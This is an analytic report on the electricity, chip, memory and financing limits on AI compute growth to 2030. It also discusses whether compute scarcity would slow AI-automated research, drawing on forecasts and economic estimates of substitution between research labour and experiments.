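Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres in 2025 and wrote that people there considered electricity supply a "solved problem", Fortune (2025) reported. China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power that year, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large power plants and storage, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. These figures are not directly comparable, because wind and solar plants rarely run at full output. Using the ratings that CSIS quotes for one American grid, 434 gigawatts would count as 56 gigawatts of dependable supply if it were all solar and 148 if it were all wind, both more than the entire American addition.

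In 2022 China also started a programme to put data centres in its western provinces, which have plenty of energy and cooler weather, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China*. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The Horinger site has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about what Colossus 1 had in September 2024. China has not been able to buy the best American chips freely, and its own are slower and scarcer. Its experience suggests that plentiful electricity isn't enough to build large AI data centres. If the United States fixed its grid, the supply of chips might be the next limit on building them there.

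### What would settle the question

In January, somebody could list every large data centre due to open that year, with the date its developer had promised, and then check each one in December. The list would have to stay fixed so that cancelled projects were still counted. Much of the information already exists, because Epoch AI tracks 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

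The investigators would need to find out what delayed each late site. If finished halls full of chips stood idle for lack of power, CSIS would be right that electricity is the limit. If halls with working power stood empty, chips would be the bottleneck, and faster grid connections would hardly help. Utilities and developers know which is true of their own sites, but satellite images often can't show whether a rack is empty.

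Prices would also help show whether power is the scarcest input. If it is, companies will pay a large premium for buildings with a working connection and resell chips they can't plug in. A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. This test would be most useful after another two or three doublings, when the largest AI companies would need too many electrical transformers to get them all by getting ahead of other buyers.

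## Forecasts of chips, energy and money for AI to 2030

Researchers usually forecast how much compute AI developers will have by extending a past trend and then checking whether suppliers could keep up. For each input, such as electricity or chips, they estimate how much the world will produce and what share one developer could get, then calculate the largest training run that share would allow. The input that allows the smallest run should be the first to stop growth.

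Epoch AI published the best-known forecast of this kind, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in August 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year and had reached roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of that growth would multiply it by 4^6, or about 4,100, giving 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. This would be 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about as large a jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

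The size of a training run is

total operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. If 20 million of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 150 days, they would perform about 2 × 10^29 operations.

### Four ceilings on the largest training run

Epoch AI estimated the power required by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But by 2030 chips would be about 4 times as efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and the run would last 3 times as long. The power needed would therefore be 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3), or about 200, times as high, at roughly 6 gigawatts.

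A single site might have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so developers would probably have to spread the largest runs over several sites. The researchers expected all American data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW of the 90 used for purposes other than AI. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80 per cent of its share to one run, that run would have about 8 GW. Distance would not be a serious obstacle, because even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, the signals for each update of the model would take only about a tenth of a second.

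The researchers expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and each year's chips to be 44 per cent faster than the last. New computing capacity would then grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Their median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run in 2030, five times as many as the example above needs.

The data ceiling depends on a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, which says that a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so

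compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video might triple the supply, though nobody knows how much a language model can learn from them. Models can also generate their own training data, but the researchers guessed that this would double the compute needed.

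Communication delay limits a training run because some of its steps have to happen one after another. A model trains on one batch of text at a time, and each batch has to wait until the chips have updated the model from the previous one. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips must exchange results at every layer before continuing. In a very large cluster this takes at least 400 microseconds per layer, however fast the chips calculate. Adding more chips makes the delay slightly longer, because messages have to pass through more switches. Developers can use fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves each update.

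Suppose a model has 1,000 layers. Each batch then takes at least 0.4 seconds, so a nine-month run has time for about 58 million batches. If each batch contains 60 million tokens, the model can train on 3.5 × 10^15 tokens. By the formula above, the largest possible run is about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, even if the chips do their calculations instantly.

| Limit | What a developer might have in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
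|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, so training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until then. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

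### What forecasters added in 2025

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that performance had doubled every nine months, while cost and power had doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus, used $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate that the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

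Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast the power needs of the largest training run in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). They used the relation

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and the length of runs 1.15-fold, power grows about 2.8-fold. They forecast growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, which would bring the largest run to 4 to 16 GW in 2030. They also thought the world's AI data centres together could plausibly exceed 100 GW by then.

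Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that the largest training run in 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The run would need about 10 GW of power and a cluster costing $200 billion. The forecasts in this section agree closely, but they are not independent, because *AI in 2030* uses data from Pilz and colleagues and all of them extend much the same trends. If those trends did not continue, the forecasts would all be wrong in the same direction.

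The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, forecasts in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that data centres' annual electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. These figures include data centres that don't run AI. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres' share was about 1.7 per cent. The agency expects this share to reach about 3 per cent in 2030. By November 2026 it had raised its forecast for data centres slightly, to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

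Data centres built mainly for AI used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects shortages of energy equipment and chips to slow this growth to about 25 per cent a year, which would triple their use between 2025 and 2030. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA: AI Data Center Energy Demand Jumped 50% in 2025* gives the forecast for 2030 as 465 TWh, an average draw of 53 GW.

### Comparing the forecasts with 2026

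Several growth rates for AI compute are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Operations used in the largest training runs, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Capacity of all AI chips in the world, in 2025 | about 3-fold |
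| Capacity that OpenAI uses, 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold |

Much of the fall from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from the choice of starting date rather than a slowdown. The earlier estimate, which Emberson gives in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate starts in 2024. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since then, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

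The 2024 forecast for chips has been accurate so far. It implied growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and actual growth of 2.5-fold is in the upper half of that range. Developers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

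The researchers' forecast for power was much too low. They expected American AI data centres to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. The 3 GW excludes cooling, which would add only about a fifth. Ostrovsky's guide estimates that the whole world had about 30 GW by the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI and EPRI assume, the country had about 15 GW, half the 2030 forecast, after two of the seven years. The researchers had deliberately relied on electricity companies' cautious growth forecasts, which did not account for how many developers would bring their own generators.

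The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts AI's power use at just over 10 GW. This roughly agrees with the estimate of 30 GW for data centres if the lower figure covers only the chips, as it probably does. Chips take about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's power, so 30 GW of data centres would contain about 12 GW of chips.

The extrapolation by Pilz and colleagues has also been close so far. If power at the leading site had doubled every year from 300 megawatts in March 2025, it would have reached about 950 megawatts by November 2026. New Carlisle, the largest site by power, had slightly more than that.

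The forecast for training runs is harder to check because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. At fourfold growth, the largest run of 2026 would have taken about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky gives only a round figure, around 10^26 FLOP, for a recent leading model. If that is roughly right, training runs have fallen behind the trend even though chip production has not. Companies may have used the extra chips for experiments and for serving users instead.

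### Growth to 2030 at two speeds

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

compute = starting compute × *g*^*t*.

The table starts from the figures for the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents and 30 GW. It assumes that chips do 40 per cent more work per watt each year, as leading AI chips recently have.

| End of year | H100-equivalents at 2.5-fold growth | Power | H100-equivalents at 4-fold growth | Power |
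|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 30 GW | 20 million | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 50 million | 54 GW | 80 million | 86 GW |
| 2027 | 125 million | 96 GW | 320 million | 245 GW |
| 2028 | 310 million | 170 GW | 1.3 billion | 700 GW |
| 2029 | 780 million | 305 GW | 5.1 billion | 2,000 GW |
| 2030 | 2 billion | 545 GW | 20 billion | 5,700 GW |

Over five years, the two growth rates produce a tenfold difference. The world's AI compute cannot keep growing fourfold until 2030, because that would require more electricity than the whole world now uses, about 3,300 GW on average.

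Even 2.5-fold annual growth looks doubtful. It would require more than five times the 100 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible, and ten times the average draw that the IEA forecasts. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, but that would explain only a small part of the gap with the IEA's forecast. If AI's electricity use only triples by 2030, as the IEA expects, and efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, compute grows 16-fold in five years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Either the IEA's forecast is far too low or growth in compute will slow considerably within a few years.

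A single company or training run can still grow fourfold a year for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 a leading training run used only about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity, according to Epoch AI. If runs grew fourfold a year and world capacity 2.5-fold, that share would reach 26 per cent in 2030, the same share that the 2024 study assumed one run could get.

The leading companies as a group have less room to grow faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. At the same growth rates, starting from 20 per cent, they would need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2029. Their growth would then have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless production sped up. In practice they would slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and others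 want chips too.

### Chip factories, packaging and memory

Chip makers need four or five years to build a new factory for leading-edge chips. They can expand advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, much faster, though it still requires specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Epoch AI reported that TSMC was on course to more than double its packaging capacity in 2024, from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month to about 35,000.

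By 2026 high-bandwidth memory had become the more serious shortage. This is fast memory, stacked in layers beside the processor, and without it the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The IEA wrote in April 2026 that a shortage had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. That suggests memory makers need more than two years to catch up with a surge in demand.

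Memory makers can produce more memory for AI chips sooner by converting production lines that make ordinary memory, but this creates shortages of ordinary memory. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to Alderson, who writes about software. AI companies can outbid makers of laptops and phones for production lines, as they have outbid other buyers of electrical transformers, but only until they have taken most of the lines.

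ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, could later limit chip production, because customers typically order them more than a year ahead. Even if TSMC built the shell of a new fab quickly, it might still have to wait for the machines. For now, TSMC can switch existing capacity from phone chips to AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip.

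### Who pays for the chips

Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. According to Epoch AI, worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. If it kept growing by 70 per cent a year, as the largest companies' investment recently has, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030. That is roughly 8 per cent of current world output, so it would be affordable only if AI had greatly enlarged the economy by then.

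Until recently Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle could pay for most of their data centres from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same pace.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic obtained chips and data centres that it could not have bought itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced the plan in November 2025. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the loans from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold to recover money, and Broadcom covers much of any remaining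 loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres under a similar arrangement, with Google backing the rent.

Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unsupported debt pays 8.5 per cent. Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the unsupported lenders are also repaid last. Still, some investors were willing to lend $4.5 billion without that support. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies.

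This is good evidence for the next year or two, but weaker for 2030. Broadcom and Google can reassure lenders because they have large, reliable incomes. But if demand for AI collapsed, they would lose sales just as they had to cover Anthropic's debts. They can also support $50 billion of loans much more easily than several trillion dollars.

The Information, a technology news site, describes capital as already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey forecast of 156 GW of demand by 2030. It estimates that total investment could approach $7 trillion, less than the $7.8 trillion that 156 GW would cost at $50 billion per gigawatt. Alderson disagrees, arguing that most delayed projects are waiting for power, chips, memory or builders, which more money would not immediately provide.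 Both could be right about different companies. Anthropic's revenue and suppliers help it borrow, while a small cloud company may have a site and customers but no lender.

### Which limit comes first

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. Some forecasters now expect the opposite. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects shortages of memory and advanced processors to hold AI back by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of his views. He thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without a crisis. The IEA forecasts a memory shortage until at least the end of 2027, which supports his view for the near term. But its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks, and CSIS considers electricity the tightest limit in the United States.

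Chips now seem more likely than power to limit the richest companies. These companies can pay more for generators and batteries instead of relying on the grid, but nobody can quickly build a substitute for a memory plant or a fab. Smaller developers may still run out of power or money first. Lenders can lose confidence within weeks, which could stop growth sooner than any physical shortage.

If funding continues, the supply of silicon wafers can be used to estimate roughly when growth in AI chip production must slow. If the computing capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually and chips get 44 per cent faster each year, chipmakers will need about 1.7 times as many wafers each year. Epoch AI expected the supply of leading-edge wafers to grow by only 5 to 20 per cent a year. If it grows by 10 per cent, AI chips will go from using 5 per cent of the supply in 2024 to using all of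 it in about 2031. After that, faster chips and new fabs would increase the capacity produced each year by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. The IEA's electricity forecast implies about the same rate of growth, but starting in 2026.

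## Whether AI research slows when compute is scarce, and what that means for take-off speed

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI takes over this research while the chip supply grows only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, a company could soon have a thousand times as much research labour but hardly any more compute for experiments. Experiments could also get a smaller share of a company's chips if it gives more of them to training runs, which according to Epoch AI could keep those runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two. How much AI research would slow depends on how well better thinking can make up for missing experiments.

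### How well thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2, and the two inputs replace each other easily. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5, and each input is of little use without the other.

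The constant-elasticity production function uses σ to calculate how fast research goes. Let *L* be research labour and *K* experimental compute, both as multiples of today's amounts. If the two inputs have equal weight, then

pace of research = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*). With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and if compute stays at 1 while labour rises to 1,000, the pace is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2.

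| Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the pace cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), however many researchers join. Ten times as much compute would raise that limit tenfold.

The formula also assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may make the same discovery, in which case the second adds almost nothing. If each doubling of research effort raised the pace by only 41 per cent, for example, the 32-fold gain in the table would shrink to less than sixfold.

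### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company will choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that gets its research done. If it buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers must be good substitutes.

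Their first estimate of the elasticity σ was 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. With σ this high, a shortage of chips would not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

Their second estimate accounts for the growth of AI models. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Each operation became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't replace large experiments with extra staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically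 indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates have opposite implications for the r condition, under which software progress accelerates if r is above 1. That threshold is right if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2, because doubling the labour raises research effort only by a factor of √2. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if it would also have accelerated with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

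The data are too weak to choose between the estimates. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had a research compute figure only for OpenAI in 2024, from a news report that put it at a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 per cent.

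A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio implies that companies could run the same number of large experiments every year, so under that assumption the data can't show what happens when the number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson, writing for Forethought, calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Estimates from other parts of the economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With those values in the formula above, even unlimited AI labour would speed up research only 2- to 100-fold. One estimate for American manufacturing, 0.7, would put the limit at about fivefold.

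He doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They mostly come from cases where labour per machine varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands. The figures also tend to measure effects within a year or so. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, the workers get in each other's way until managers reorganise the work, but fast AI researchers might reorganise theirs within days.

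The estimates also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of workers becoming cleverer. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times faster.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments with such models. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If these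 experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.8, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same decade and could have made up for part of the shortage.

A commenter on the essay shows that the formula gives absurd results when stretched too far. If the world's only AI researcher were a slow thinker called Bob, who had all of today's chips and assumed a low elasticity, he would calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make research only about four times as fast. Yet today's companies are far more than four times as fast as Bob. His calculation goes wrong because the formula gives researchers and chips equal weight at any starting point, even though Bob is short of colleagues rather than chips. Nobody knows whether today's companies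 are short of researchers, chips or both.

Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He thinks the exact value would make little difference early in an explosion, but under the formula it seems to matter fairly soon. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 20 and 316. He defines an explosion as software gains within one year equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 per cent.

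### Algorithms that need larger training runs

In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), Davidson partly conceded a different objection, accepting that much of the progress in algorithms may come from methods that work only in large training runs. If so, progress could be much slower once those runs stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea, in which

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*,

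where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *T* stays at 10. Improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement achieves nothing until *T* grows. Millions of brilliant AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms that nobody had the compute to use.

Some evidence points to a milder effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found algorithms for the first stage of training had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. But companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were looking for them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

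### What a doubled pace rules out

Davidson also thinks recent progress at Anthropic has refuted the most pessimistic views about compute. He relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI assistance. He argues that σ can't be as low as some economists suggest if AI labour has already had that much effect.

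The estimate doesn't quite show this. On METR's figures, AI help made research about 1.7 times as fast. With σ = 0.5, a fivefold increase in research labour would be enough to produce that speed-up, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.7. Fivefold isn't far above the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

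METR's estimate is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3- to 3-fold and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If AI assistance made research four times as fast without a matching increase in chips, an elasticity of 0.5 would be very hard to defend.

### How efficiently AI chooses experiments

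Better judgement can save compute, because a researcher who chooses the right experiments needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this by giving AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. Each participant could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Participants described the experiments they wanted, and the same separate AI model wrote the code and reported the results for everyone, so programming skill made little difference.

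The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and an AI model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since then. The production function multiplies *K* by this number. At σ = 0.8, replacing expert judgement with that of Opus 5.5 would raise the limit on research speed from 16 to about 37 without any new chips. If the multiplier kept doubling every 3 months, it would grow 16-fold a year, much faster than the chip supply.

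But the models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Once a model passes the expert's best score, the multiplier depends mainly on how soon the model reached that score, not on how far it goes on to exceed it. During a take-off, AI would have to keep improving on the best existing methods, so the slower trend may be the better guide.

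Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. They found no newly invented components in these or in the experts' submissions. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When they hid it from two models on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be due to chance.

One test comes close to measuring how well extra thinking can substitute for compute. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, had to think for longer between experiments. This reduced the chip time it needed to reach the same score by a factor of 1.38, but raised the total cost by 53 per cent. The confidence interval for the reduction factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true saving could be zero. A larger version of the test could show how much compute extra thinking saves.

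TasteVal gives every participant a problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose one. Other evidence suggests that AI is weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while other people agreed with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. A laboratory that relied on such models might run its experiments efficiently but waste them on the wrong questions.

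Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that had relied on guesses about research judgement. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Better judgement alone kept progress accelerating in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent. They call the new forecast a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments.

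### A 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ. They ask how much one improvement in AI raises the productivity of the research that leads to the next. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per gain in efficiency > 1.

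The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. Progress therefore accelerates if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

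At exactly that rate, 4.5 points double research effort, which is just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rate from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, each doubling of efficiency takes about a third longer than the one before. The staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive to reach the threshold.

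The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising, so the figure could be too low for the newest models. But it relies on people's opinions of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are inflated.

The threshold is just as uncertain. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so the feedback would already sustain itself. However, research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

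Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that the feedback is stronger. Since December 2025, each one-point rise in ECI has come with a rise of about 15 per cent in the compute multiplier. They calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, this would make progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider realistic. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only under favourable assumptions. The feedback might therefore be too weak to sustain progress while people did part of the work, but become strong enough soon after AI took over the rest.

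### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of calculation, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. As in Amdahl's law, almost all the remaining compute then goes to the part AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to work on the next obstacle.

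AI progress could also accelerate in only some areas. To keep speeding up its own development, AI needs only the abilities used in AI research. These could keep improving faster and faster if computers can check the results, while other abilities are held back by a lack of data. AI might then double its skill at improving training methods several times in a year but remain mediocre at managing a hospital or repairing machines. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration in benchmark scores was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

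Reed predicts a similar gap between AI research and work such as chip-making. Cunningham and colleagues think the gap could close suddenly if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns from very little data, though nobody has shown that this would happen early in a take-off.

### When the finished system doesn't fit on the chips

A company could also discover how to build a superintelligence but lack the compute to train or run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats this problem separately from the question of whether AI research speeds itself up. In its model, progress amplifies itself, like the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor, if *R*, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, is above 1.

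The length of the development cycle limits how fast this amplification can happen, however large the research effort, because each improvement has to go into a new model before it can help produce the next improvement. If *R* = 2 and the cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months.

Burtsev then adds physical headroom, which is the compute available when software would otherwise reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), divided by the compute AGI needs. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, which compounds to about 28 per cent annually. In the scenario he uses, software alone would take about 12 years to go from AGI to superintelligence.

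He considers headroom of 8, 2 and 0.75. With headroom of 2, for example, capacity must grow 100/2 = 50-fold before it can support superintelligence. At his rate, this takes

ln 50 / 0.25 ≈ 16 years.

If capacity instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, it takes ln 50 / ln 2.5, or about 4 years.

| Headroom at AGI | Effect in Burtsev's model | Wait for enough capacity at 28 per cent a year | Wait at 2.5-fold a year |
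|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No delay | 10 years | 3 years |
| 2 | Delays superintelligence | 16 years | 4 years |
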